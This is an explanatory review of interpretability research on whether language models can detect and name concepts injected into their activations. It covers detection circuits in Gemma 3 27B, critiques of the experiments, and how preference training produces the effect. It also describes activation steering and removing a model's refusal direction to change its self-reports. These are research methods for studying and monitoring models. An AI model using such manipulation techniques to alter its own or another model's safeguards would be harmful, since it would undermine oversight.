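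Entropy neurons sit in the MLP of the last layer and rely on layer normalisation, which rescales the final vector according to its size before the unembedding. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, this vector has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions have almost no effect on the unembedding's output. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions, which makes the vector larger without favouring any token. The normalisation then divides everything by a larger number, so all the logits shrink together. For example, if only two tokens are possible and their logits are 4 and 2, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. If the logits shrink to 2 and 1, the probabilities become 73% and 27%, so the model still favours the same token but with less confidence.

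To confirm this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average activation and measured how much the model's prediction error changed, first with the normalisation scale free to change and then with it held constant. Holding the scale constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it greatly reduced the effect of six entropy neurons, in some cases to a small fraction. They found entropy neurons in several model families, with up to 7 billion parameters. They also describe token frequency neurons, which move the prediction towards or away from the general frequency of words, a sensible fallback when the model has little other information.

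When a text repeats an earlier passage, entropy neurons lower the model's confidence that the repetition will continue, so the model is less confidently wrong if it doesn't. These neurons evidently respond to something about the state of the prediction, but they sit in the last layer, so the model can't use their output when it processes later tokens. If asked how sure it was, the model could use at most the earlier signals that drove them. Claude 3.5 Haiku has late-layer features that may play a similar role. One of them is active just before the model writes "Austin" and makes that word less likely. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate confidence, but are unsure of their exact role.

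A model can write "I am 90% certain" whatever probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer, so confidence stated in words needs a separate explanation. Lindsey cites work by Lin and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its uncertainty in words. Its statements were calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time, and this carried over moderately well to new kinds of question. The good calibration could have come from learning to read a signal of its own uncertainty, or from learning to estimate from the kind of question how often it gets such questions right.

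In a chat version of the original Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature whose activation just before an answer helped to predict errors. Using the feature to tell a randomly chosen wrong answer from a randomly chosen right one works about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The feature is also active in ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation, so it may represent the unknown in general, including the model's own lack of knowledge. This correlation doesn't establish that the model uses the feature when it describes its confidence.

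Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure that it knew a given player, film, city or song, allowing only yes or no as answers. The model leaned towards yes even for unknown names, although its middle layers distinguished them from known ones. Adding the direction for known entities pushed the answer further towards yes, and adding the direction for unknown entities pushed it towards no. This is causal evidence that the familiarity signal affects the model's answers about what it knows, but they describe the effect as slight. In the refusal experiment, the same signal had made the model decline nearly every question. The comparison isn't quite fair, because there they also added the direction at the tokens that follow the question, and here only at the end of the name.

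## Injected concepts: what models notice and what they can name

In the Gemma 2 experiment, researchers changed what a model wrote about its own knowledge by adding a direction to its activations. In October 2025, Lindsey used the same kind of intervention, called concept injection, to test whether Claude models can introspect. Normally, when a user asks a model what it is thinking about, nobody has an independent record to check the answer against. Concept injection lets the experimenter check the answer against the concept he added.

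Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best conditions. In later experiments that measured reporting and naming separately, open models reported an injection much more often than they could name the concept. Researchers still disagree about how much a model must monitor its own processing to report an injection.

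### Making and adding a concept vector

To make a vector for a word, Lindsey asked the model to tell him about that word and recorded one layer's activations at the last token before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for 100 other words:

bread vector = activations for "bread" − average activations for the other words

The subtraction removes what all these requests have in common and leaves what is specific to bread. Lindsey made vectors for 50 randomly chosen words, including "dust", "trumpets" and "secrecy". For some demonstrations he compared two prompts instead. In one, he subtracted the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters, and Opus 4.1 described the resulting vector as relating to loudness or shouting.

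He added each vector to the residual stream at the layer where he had recorded it:

new activations = old activations + strength × bread vector

In the prompt, a researcher says they can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. The model's reply is fixed as "Ok." The researcher then announces the first trial and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts just before the words "Trial 1" and continues while the model writes its answer. Control trials use the same text without an injection. The production models (the versions Anthropic released) gave no false positives in 100 control trials.

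Lindsey tried four strengths at layers spread over the whole depth of each model, with 50 trials for each combination. Opus 4.1 did best at a layer about two thirds of the way through, at strengths 2 and 4, but most trials failed even there. At high strengths the concept took over the model's replies, which the researchers called "brain damage", according to VentureBeat. The 20% success rate is also uncertain, because ten successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 33%, and the best result from many combinations tends to overstate the true rate a little.

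### Why the "yes" has to come first

The 20% counts only replies that Claude Sonnet 4, the grader, judged to be coherent, to claim detection, and to name the right concept or something close to it. The claim also had to come before the concept or together with it, so a model failed if it wrote "bread" and only then said that bread must be the injected thought.

It matters whether the model answers "yes" before it mentions the concept, because steering tends to make a model write about the concept anyway. Once it has written "bread", it can infer the interference from its own text, and its report then fails Lindsey's criterion of internality. If the "yes" comes first, the text up to that point is the same as in a control trial, and only the activations differ.

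The model might also give an early "yes" without detecting the injected concept. The vector might push the model toward talking about bread, and claiming to detect a thought would give it an opening to do so. To test this, Lindsey changed the last line of the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then mention bread after either answer, but Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

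The explanation in the original prompt evidently helps the model report the injection. When Lindsey left it out and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 replies suggested introspective awareness.

Training matters too. The pretrained models that Lindsey tested often reported injections that had not happened, and none named injected concepts more often than it gave these false positives. Some variants trained to avoid refusals also had many false positives. Among the other Claude models, more capable ones were not consistently better at the task. Size may not be decisive either. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) followed Lindsey's procedure with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Llama also named the injected concept 20% of the time,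 though the matching score doesn't establish a shared mechanism.

### Lindsey's candidate mechanisms

Lindsey doesn't find it very mysterious that a model can name an injected concept, since steered models talk about the concept anyway. It is harder to explain how the model can answer "yes" when asked whether it notices an injected concept, because it has to compute whether its activations fit the rest of the context.

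He suggests an anomaly detector, a circuit that becomes active when the activations differ from what is expected in the context. In the simplest version, an MLP would have one neuron for each direction it checks, and each neuron would respond to unusually strong activity along its direction. The circuit must also somehow take the context into account, because strong activity for bread is normal in a recipe but odd in a conversation about interpretability research.

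The detector may also respond to only some directions. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It reported random vectors only once they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and then in only 9 of 100 trials. This is evidence that the detector does not respond to the size of the disturbance alone. None of the models was trained with concept injection, so any detector must have developed for some other purpose, which Lindsey leaves open.

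Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests that models do not rely on one general monitor. He injected a concept at the tokens of an unrelated sentence and asked the models either to repeat the sentence or to give the word that came to mind when reading it. They could often both copy the sentence correctly and name the injected word. Lindsey thinks the two instructions activate different attention heads, which collect different information from the same positions. Such heads would be machinery shared with other tasks, because almost everything a model does depends on using the right heads for the instruction.

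For Opus 4.1, the best layer for this task was the same as for detecting injected thoughts. When the model had to judge whether it had meant to say a word the experimenter had forced into its reply, the best layer was only slightly past the middle. In both tasks, the sentences were of the same kind and the injection was at the same tokens, so the difference probably comes from how the model answers each question. This fits Lindsey's preferred explanation of several narrow circuits, some of them reused from ordinary tasks, but doesn't identify any of those circuits.

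### Detection and naming in two large open models

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (March 2026, revised April 2026). They used Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, which are among the largest open models, and added 771 concepts to Lindsey's 50. They tested Qwen on each concept at 15 layers and five strengths, for a total of 61,575 injection trials.

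| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest detection rate | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Highest rate of correct naming | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False positives without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Highest false positive rate the controls leave open | 9.5% | 5.8% |

The last row is based on the chance of seeing no false positives in n trials, which is (1 − p) to the power n if the true false positive rate is p. For 30 trials, that chance is 5% when p is 9.5%, and for 50 trials, it is 5% when p is 5.8%. The controls therefore rule out a rate near 53.9% or 31.7%, but not occasional false positives, which would matter at the layers where detection was rare. The controls also involve no injection, so they can't show whether an injection makes the model more likely to say "yes" without any monitoring.

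Lederman and Mahowald's scoring method affects the other figures. They calculated detection rates only from coherent replies, including those in which the model denied having thoughts. Strong injections garble many replies, and for Llama they accepted strengths that left as few as 5% of replies coherent at some layer. They also counted a guess as correct if it was loosely related to the concept, such as "weather" for lightning, which raises the naming rates.

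Their main claim is that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models can tell something is unusual but can't reliably identify what it is. Four experiments support this claim.

The first analysis looked at the wrong guesses. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of these guesses (74.8%) were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the content, their errors should lean towards the injected concept, but the guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant and common words. The loose scoring weakens this argument somewhat, because it had already counted near misses as correct. But partial access would not explain why about three quarters of Qwen's remaining guesses were "apple".

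"Apple" seems to be close to a default word for Qwen. When asked to name a word, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%. Llama gives it only 0.01%, so a default can't be the whole explanation. Qwen's probability for "apple" also stayed very low in every layer when the injection prompt was used without an injection. Lederman and Mahowald don't determine where the habit comes from.

The second experiment replaced the model's fixed "Ok." with the concept itself, so that the model appeared to have answered "Blood." to the researcher's introduction. Qwen's rate of correct naming rose by as much as 20 percentage points, from 10.5% to 30.9% at one layer, and Llama's rose by up to 13 points. The models could now read the word in the conversation. Detection also improved, but by less than naming.

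In controls without an injection, neither model claimed to detect one, although the odd word appeared in the text. When shown the same exchange as a conversation with another model, Qwen judged in 58% of cases that the other model had received an injection, and Llama did so in 29%. The models could therefore treat the stray word as a clue about another model, but the word alone was not enough to make them report an injection in themselves.

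In their third experiment, Lederman and Mahowald steered Qwen only during the prompt, not during its reply. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the correct concept much less often, especially after injections in the middle and later layers. Much of the naming in the original setup apparently came from steering during the reply. Qwen's "yes" answers seem to depend on what the injection did while the model processed the prompt.

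This result also bears on Lindsey's 20%, since he too steered throughout the reply. Vogel, a researcher who ran injection experiments on smaller models, points out that active steering makes the concept's name more likely at every position, so correct naming can't be distinguished from the steering's direct effect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) removes the injection before the question and still finds evidence of the concept in the cache.

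The fourth experiment measured when the guesses appeared, using injections at four relatively early layers where detection was strong and most replies were coherent. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after about 15 words for the earliest layer and about 43 for the latest. By the 43rd word, the steering may have shown in the text the model had already written. Correct guesses were also unstable. The model named the right concept in every repetition for only nine of 6,568 combinations of concept, layer and strength. If the same signal supplied both the "yes" and the name, the names should have been as early and as consistent as the detections.

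These findings fit an anomaly detector that signals only that something in the context is out of place. The model could then answer the yes-or-no question, but it would have to get a name from steering, the text or a default such as "apple". Lederman and Mahowald compare this with the influential account of human introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people often make up explanations of their own behaviour after the event.

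### A general push towards "yes"

An injection might make a model say "yes" to anything. Godet makes this objection in the blog post *Introspection or confusion?*, after trying a simplified version of Lindsey's experiment on Mistral Small, with 22 billion parameters, and on smaller Qwen and Llama models. He asked each model whether it detected an injected thought and added a vector for capital letters at the last token. He also asked whether it believed that 1 + 1 = 3. Instead of counting answers, he measured how far the model leaned one way:

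leaning = logit of "Yes" − logit of "No"

Without steering, the difference between the two logits is strongly negative for both questions. As Godet increased the steering strength, the difference rose for both, in much the same pattern at every layer. He suggests that this happens because the difference averages about zero across all sorts of contexts, so almost any large disturbance will move a very negative value towards zero.

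Counting yes and no answers can hide this effect. Suppose the model's leaning toward "yes" starts at −4 when it is asked about injected thoughts and at −8 when it is asked whether 1 + 1 = 3. If the injection adds 6 to both, they become +2 and −2. The model now reports an injected thought and still rejects 1 + 1 = 3, although the injection affected both questions equally.

Lindsey had anticipated this objection. He injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in yes answers. Godet replies that Lindsey did not publish the data and that answers alone would not reveal a push too weak to change them. Godet also says that his own experiments have no bearing on larger models. A reader repeated them on Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. For some concepts,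 the tendency to answer yes rose together on both questions, while for others it rose first, or only, on the question about injection.

Lederman and Mahowald asked their two large models a similar set of 20 questions while injecting ten of the most detectable concepts, with 750 injection trials for each question and model. For most questions that the models had answered "no" without an injection, the rate of "yes" stayed below 3%. The main exceptions were Qwen's answers about whether it had a special interest in fruits, which were "yes" in 22.7% of trials and fit its tendency to say "apple", and Llama's answers about whether snakes have eyelids, which were "yes" in 11.2%.

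They also used the logit lens to compare "yes" and "no" inside the network, which comes close to the continuous measure that Godet wanted. Even when a model answered "no" after an injection, its middle layers favoured "yes" many times more strongly than in control trials, and the late layers reversed this. On the unrelated questions, injection mostly left the balance unchanged or moved it towards "no", so a push towards "yes" on every question can't explain the detections in these two models. The middle-layer results also suggest that the models' answers understate how often some signal of the injection is present.

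This test does not rule out a narrower bias. The question about injected thoughts comes with an unusual introduction, and in that setting an injection might make a model more willing to accept strange claims. Lederman and Mahowald kept the introduction and changed the claim. They told Qwen that on half the trials they could give it the sensation of having hands, then injected a concept as before. Qwen claimed to feel hands in 29% of cases. When asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, it answered "yes" in 16.3% of cases at one setting, and never without an injection.

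Detection rates for real injections in comparable conditions were roughly 30% to 60%. Lederman and Mahowald infer that steering makes the model more willing to accept unusual claims, but it accepts the true and plausible one more readily, which is consistent with some real access to its internal states. The difference from the cow question supports their inference. The hands result is harder to interpret because that question also concerns the model's own condition. A detector might register that something is wrong, and the model might then describe it in whatever terms the question offers. Alternatively, the injection might make the model worse at judging what is plausible. Under either explanation, the model could claim to detect an injected thought without having identified it as one.

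### Inference from an odd-looking prompt

A model could also detect an injection indirectly, by what Lederman and Mahowald call probability matching. Injecting the concept of bread makes the model assign a higher probability to text about bread. The prompt is about interpretability research, so it seems improbable, and the model could infer from this that someone has interfered. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to inferring that you are drunk because the room is spinning. The model would be using information about its own condition, but only through its effect on how probable the text seems.

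To test for this, they injected the concept into the model while it read a transcript of a researcher questioning another AI model, and asked whether that other model had received an injection. If an odd-looking prompt explains the reports, the model should say "yes" about the other model as often as about itself. When the injection was relatively early in the network, Qwen said "yes" about itself far more often than about the other model, by as much as 51 percentage points. For late injections, the two rates were close.

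The first version of the paper concluded that the models had two mechanisms, probability matching and direct access to their internal states. In the April version, Lederman and Mahowald are no longer confident about direct access. The transcript had made the third-person prompt longer than the original, so they wrote equally long prompts that presented the transcript as the model's own conversation. Qwen's reports after early injections became rare with these prompts too, so the large gap between the original and third-person prompts seems to have come mainly from the prompt's format.

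Lederman and Mahowald then asked Qwen, in a short third-person prompt, about injections into another participant called "Chat". Qwen claimed detection much more often than with the long transcript, but in many cases still less often than when asked about itself. The remaining gap favours direct access, but they no longer treat it as strong evidence, because the results change so much with the wording and the prompt uses an unfamiliar role. They still hold that detection is content-agnostic. They now doubt that Qwen's first-person reports reflect introspection at the layers where it answered "yes" about the other model nearly as often as about itself.

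Singh and colleagues studied the same problem by adding trials that leave the activations unchanged, but in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept and that everything it wants to say relates to it. When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had to choose between reporting an injection and reporting none, the models reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the ordinary trials but also frequently labelled the manipulated prompts as injections.

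Singh and colleagues then added a third answer option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and favoured the answer that its activations had been altered. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but failed with three. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity.

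The stray word "Blood." had produced no false positives in the larger models, so not everything odd in a prompt triggers a report. An instruction to obsess over a concept is a much stronger manipulation, and it probably changes the activations in some of the same ways as an injection. A detector that reads activations could therefore detect an unusual state without having any information about its cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor might have this limitation. Their experiment counts against the claim that models specifically recognise interventions on their activations, but it doesn't settle whether something in the network registers unusual states.

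### Causal bypassing

Lindsey uses injection to test whether a model's report is grounded in the state it describes, but injection shows only that the report depends on the intervention. The intervention may produce a true self-report by a route that doesn't pass through that state, which Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing. Naming is the clearest example, since a vector for bread can produce the word "bread" directly, like the push towards "love" in Lindsey's thought experiment.

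Detecting an injection is less open to causal bypassing than naming the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports the argument that detection is the strongest existing test against such bypassing, because the vector for bread has no direct connection to the idea of having received an injection. The argument would fail if the vector also pushed the model directly towards answering "yes", so it depends on the controls for that bias. In the large models, those controls rule out a push towards "yes" on all questions, but the answers about hands and the cow leave open the possibility of a push that depends on the experiment's framing.

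More control questions can reduce the doubt, but each new question differs from the original in some way that could explain a different answer. A better test is to trace the injection's effect through the layers, find the components that turn it into a "yes", and disable them. Researchers have done this in Gemma 3 27B.

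## The detection circuit in Gemma 3 27B

Google has published transcoders for Gemma 3 27B, so researchers can follow an injected concept through the model layer by layer. Macar, Yang and colleagues did this in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (March 2026). They found an injection activates a very large number of features, most of them in the next few layers. Together, these features switch off a much smaller group of features in later layers that otherwise makes the model answer "no".

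The researchers used Lindsey's prompt with 500 concepts and injected them at layer 37 with strength 4, the setting at which the model most often both reported an injection and named the concept. It reported an injection in 38.2% of trials on average, but the rate varied widely between concepts. It did so every time for garlic and in 97% of trials for trees, but never for silk, mirrors or irony. The concepts it detected best tended to be concrete and distinctive, whereas Opus 4.1 had done best with abstract nouns.

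Whether the model gave false positives depended on the trial number in the prompt. It gave none when the number was between 1 and 10, but some other numbers produced them, and "Trial 30" reliably led it to report a thought about apples.

### Finding the layers

To find out which components matter, Macar and colleagues disabled them one at a time, replacing the output of one layer's MLP during an injected run with its average output without an injection. Disabling the layer 45 MLP had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. They also did the reverse, copying outputs from injected runs into clean ones, and only the layer 45 MLP raised detection significantly.

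Disabling a whole layer's attention had little effect. The researchers also examined the 50 attention heads with the largest estimated influence on the answer. They trained probes on the residual stream to predict whether the model would detect a concept. Adding any one head's output did not meaningfully improve the predictions.

This shows that no single head or attention layer is essential. Attention as a whole may still be important, because if several heads carry the same information, the others can supply it when one is removed. In a separate analysis of how the injection affects the answer, attention played some part, mainly in layers 39 and 61.

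### Gates that promote "no"

The researchers next looked for individual features that influence the answer directly. For each feature, they calculated:

push towards "yes" = activation × alignment of the feature's output with ("yes" − "no")

They took the 200 features with the most negative scores, which push hardest towards "no", and called them gates. The gates are in layers 45 to 61. In ordinary text, the top-ranked gate, in layer 45, is active just before an emphatic "no", as in "a resounding no" or "he could hardly say no".

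This gate is highly active when nothing has been injected. Its activation falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add the concept vector or subtract it, so a graph of activation against injection strength looks like an upside-down V.

In the main test of the gates, an ablation, Macar and colleagues reset each gate to its value in a run without an injection. The gates are active in such a run, so this ablation switched them back on rather than off. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, even though the concept was still present in the residual stream.

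Conversely, copying the gates' values from injected runs into clean runs made the model falsely claim to detect an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. This is about two thirds of the rate with a real injection, so other components must account for the rest.

The researchers chose features that push towards "no" as the gates, so switching them back on was bound to favour that answer. But they also tested the 200 features that push hardest towards "yes", and neither resetting them nor copying their values into clean runs made much difference. So the injection works mainly by turning off features that push towards "no", which the selection method did not guarantee.

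### Evidence carriers

A gate's upside-down V must depend on earlier features that turn changes in either direction into a signal that suppresses the gate. The gate can't produce this shape directly from the injected vector, because a transcoder feature responds to a weighted sum of its inputs. If adding a vector lowers that sum, subtracting the vector raises it.

A simplified example shows how two features could do this. Let s be the injection strength, with negative values when the vector is subtracted. One feature becomes active when s is positive and the other when s is negative, and each lowers the gate by 2 for every unit of strength. If the gate starts at 10, then:

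gate = 10 − 2 × |s|, but never below 0

The gate drops to 4 when s is either 3 or −3, and it is off at 5 and −5.

Macar and colleagues call such earlier features evidence carriers. They suggest that each carrier responds to particular directions and that together the carriers cover many of the ways activations can depart from normal. This resembles the anomaly detector Lindsey imagined, which had one neuron for each direction. The researchers searched for features that become more active as the injection gets stronger and whose output suppresses the gates. They found hundreds of thousands, with the most in layer 38, immediately above the injection.

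Some carriers are related to the injected concept. For example, a feature for geological terms responds to granite, and one for astronomy responds to constellations. Other carriers respond to several unrelated concepts and normally represent aspects of style, such as emphatic interjections.

For six concepts, the researchers reset all the carriers to the values they have without an injection and measured the top gate. Its activation roughly doubled, from 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Resetting features with little estimated influence on the gate left it almost unchanged. The carriers also suppressed the gate for monuments, a concept the model never reported. Concepts with low detection rates generally suppressed the gate less, so the model may miss them because the gate still promotes "no" too strongly.

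The carriers affected the model's answers more gradually. Resetting 441,000 of them reduced detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, a smaller drop than the researchers got from at most 200 gates. Copying the carriers' injected values into clean runs raised detection to only about 10.5%.

The 441,000 carriers make up about 7% of the transcoder features in layers 38 to 61. Resetting so many features undoes much of what the injection did to the network, so detection would probably fall even if the carriers had no special role in detection. The evidence that the carriers form a distinct group is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the gates.

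### Why one direction can't explain detection

A simpler explanation would need neither carriers nor gates. Perhaps some concept vectors happen to point partly in a direction that makes the model answer "yes". Macar and colleagues tested this by dividing the concepts into 242 that the model reported in at least 32% of trials and 258 that it reported less often. The difference between the two groups' average vectors gives a direction, and each concept vector can then be written as a sum:

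concept vector = part along this direction + remainder

If the direction fully explained detection, swapping the first part between the groups would turn detected concepts into missed ones and vice versa, and swapping the remainders would have no effect.

| Concepts | Detection, unchanged | First part exchanged | Remainder exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
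| Usually missed | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

In fact, the two exchanges had similar effects, so the remainder also contains information that matters for detection.

The researchers also injected the difference between two concepts in both orders, for example trees minus bread and then bread minus trees. Both vectors triggered reports for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of usually detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of usually missed concepts. If detection required a high enough value along a single direction, the model could report at most one vector from each pair, because the two are exact opposites.

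The single direction still explains part of the variation, but it seems to have little to do with self-monitoring. Under the logit lens, one end is associated with words such as "facts" and "knowledge", and the other with "confused" and "ambiguous". Prompts about code and science fall towards the first end, while self-corrections and questions about the model's own identity fall towards the second. Steering along the direction makes the model more assertive and enthusiastic, so it may report garlic so readily partly because the garlic vector makes it more assertive in general.

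The size of the vectors does not explain which concepts the model detects. If anything, it reported concepts with larger vectors slightly less often (correlation −0.15), which counts against the kind of simple threshold rule that Singh and colleagues imagined.

### Naming the concept

Macar and colleagues tested naming separately by starting the model's reply with a statement that it had detected an injected thought and letting the model complete the sentence with the concept. Naming improved as they moved the injection towards the last layers, whereas detection was best for injections near the middle. A late injection can push the concept's name almost directly into the output, but an injection after layer 45 cannot affect the gates in that layer.

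Detection and naming also responded differently to ablation. Switching the gates back on removed about three quarters of the detections but lowered correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Resetting the carriers lowered it further, to 38.3%, which makes sense if many of them represent something about the concept.

This may explain the pattern that Lederman and Mahowald describe in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a version of their paper under another title. The carriers contain information about geology or astronomy, but they all act on the same gates, which only push more or less strongly towards "no". Most information about the particular concept is lost as the signal passes through the gates, so the model has to get that information by another route to name the concept.

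### How training produces the circuit

Before post-training, Gemma 3 27B reported detecting an injection in 42.3% of trials without one. With injections up to strength 4, it did so in 39.5% to 41.7% of trials, so its answers did not indicate whether anything had been injected. The top gate's upside-down V was much weaker in this base model, and disabling individual layers had no clear effect on its answers.

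Macar and colleagues studied when detection appears by testing OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have released copies of the model from several stages of training. After supervised finetuning, the stage following pretraining in which the model learns to imitate good replies, it still gave many false positives. After the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), false positives fell almost to zero, while the model still reported some injections.

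DPO uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. For each pair, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of preferred reply − gain of rejected reply))

A reply's gain is the increase in its log-probability compared with the frozen copy, and β is a constant, usually 0.1 in these experiments. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, both gains are zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred reply's gain is 5 and the rejected reply's gain is −5, σ rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. Supervised finetuning only makes the good reply more likely, without comparing it to a rejected one.

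The researchers then trained their own variants on 5,000 of the pairs used for OLMo, starting from the supervised model except where the table shows otherwise. They scored each variant by its detection rate minus its false positive rate.

| Training | Detection minus false positives, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |
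| DPO with preferences assigned at random | +0.6 |
| Supervised finetuning on the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 |

A negative score means that the model claimed an injection more often when there was none than when there was one. Learning to prefer the better reply to the worse one mattered more than the subject matter of the training. Training only on mathematics gave +7.8 and training only on code gave +8.3, so the model did not need examples about its own thoughts.

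It is not obvious why training on preferences about mathematics should help a model notice injections. Much of the improvement seems to come from learning to answer "no" when nothing has been injected, and the gates produce that answer. The base model may already have information about an injection but not use it when answering. Rubin and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3 32B could usually pick out the sentence whose activations they had altered.

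A commenter on the forum summary of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* similarly suggests that preference training connects existing information to a new response, so reporting an injection needs no special machinery for introspection. The suggestion is based on the commenter's group's research into refusals. In Qwen3-8B, the group had found an attention head that activates other heads when a request is harmful. They had also found models that represented sensitive content before post-training but didn't yet refuse to discuss it. The suggestion is plausible but untested, since it rests on a resemblance between two circuits in different models.

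DPO also does not fully explain Gemma's score. When Macar and colleagues applied it to Gemma's base model, the best score was +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's finished model. With β at 0.1, the value that had worked for OLMo, the score was −4.9. They could not reproduce Google's full training and do not know how it produces the gates.

### Raising the detection rate

Post-training also teaches models to refuse harmful requests and often to deny having thoughts. Earlier research had traced refusals to one direction in the residual stream, the average activations for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Macar and colleagues removed most of this direction from Gemma's activations and injected concepts at strength 2, because the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. The model detected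 and correctly named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%.

Removing the refusal direction may simply have made the model more likely to say "yes". A shift of about 2.7 in the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits would raise detection from 10.8% to 63.8%. The same shift would raise a false positive rate of 0.5%, which could easily look like zero in a small number of trials, to about 7%. This calculation is rough because it treats all concepts alike, but it shows that detection could rise this much without the model getting better at distinguishing injected runs from clean ones.

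Four other open models also improved when the researchers removed the refusal direction, though by less than Gemma. Removing a random direction of matched size did not generally help. The researchers also used DPO to train models to prefer replies that affirmed having internal states over replies that denied having them. Detection rose in most of the models, and false positives stayed near zero. Training them to express emotion mainly increased false positives, and training them to hedge had no effect.

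The gates are not part of the refusal mechanism, since the top gate kept its upside-down V after the refusal direction was removed. This suggests that two separate obstacles make a report less likely, a default answer of "no" to the question and a learned tendency to avoid claiming thoughts.

The researchers also trained a single bias vector, which they added to one MLP's output in every run. They trained it on examples covering 400 concepts, where the target reply was "yes" with the concept's name after an injection and "no" otherwise. On 100 other concepts, a bias vector at layer 29 raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and detection with correct naming by 54.7 points, without any false positives.

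The bias vector is the same in injected and clean runs, so the rest of the network must already respond differently to the two for the model to distinguish them. Macar and colleagues conclude that the vector amplifies an existing ability, but the model may use a different route when the vector is present. The vector contains a general push towards "yes" and suppresses the top gate. When the vector is present, the features with the most influence on the answer are mainly in layers 58 to 61. The gain therefore doesn't show how well the original circuit could perform.

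The bias vector did not improve self-knowledge in general. The model's detection of text that someone else had written into its reply fell from 36.3% to 16.1%. On one set of test questions, the rate at which it mentioned a hint that had changed its answer fell from 37.5% to 21.5%. Its replies were about half as long in these tests, probably because the training examples were short and confident. A general monitor should have improved at several kinds of self-report at once, so these results fit Lindsey's idea of narrow circuits better.

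### Criticism and later evidence

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output accurately without computing it in the same way (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, 2026), so the gates and carriers may not exist as units in Gemma itself. However, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features, including some for a smaller Gemma 3 model, closely match single neurons. Nobody seems to have checked whether the gates do.

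The causal tests depend less on this question, because Macar and colleagues changed the output of the real MLPs. The tests are good evidence that what the layers write along the gates' directions affects the answer, but weaker evidence that the gates are the right way to divide up the computation.

Zou and colleagues did not use transcoders. They also did not use a language model to grade the replies, which removed another possible source of error. Their "gate heads" are attention heads in smaller models, including Gemma 3 12B, and are different from the gate features in Gemma 3 27B. In both cases, resetting them to their values from a run without injection suppresses reports.

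The findings on attention probably differ because the tasks differ. Zou and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten earlier tokens, so attention had to carry the information to the end of the prompt. In Lindsey's procedure, the injection continues through the prompt's last token, where the MLPs can process it without attention. Zou and colleagues also chose their heads as a group, which can reveal an effect that disabling heads one at a time would miss.

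Their results also show that size is not decisive. Random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors did not let the models locate the change. The concepts that the models located best changed the gate heads' inputs only slightly more than other concepts did, but those changes were better aligned with what the heads read. It is still unclear whether the models detect a concept or only its effect on the rest of the computation. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) proposes comparing each injection with another disturbance matched for its impact on the model.

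The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* extends Godet's objection with tests on 14 open models, including Gemma 3 27B. In these tests, injections tend to weaken any confident answer, including a firm "yes" when the model is asked whether the Earth is round. On this view, a model can report an injected thought without detecting it.

However, weakening alone can't explain the highest detection rates. It brings "yes" and "no" closer to equal odds, so it should not raise detection far above 50%, but Gemma reported 55 of the 500 concepts in at least 90% of trials. Weakening may still explain some reports of less detectable concepts, and the post's averages include layers where detection is poor.

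In a second experiment, the author injected one concept and asked the model whether it detected a different one. No model said "yes" significantly more often when asked about the injected concept. The author takes this as evidence against introspection, but the gates would produce the same result because they respond similarly to many different concepts. The result is evidence against the model recognising a particular thought, but the model may still detect that something is unusual.

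### What kind of module the circuit is

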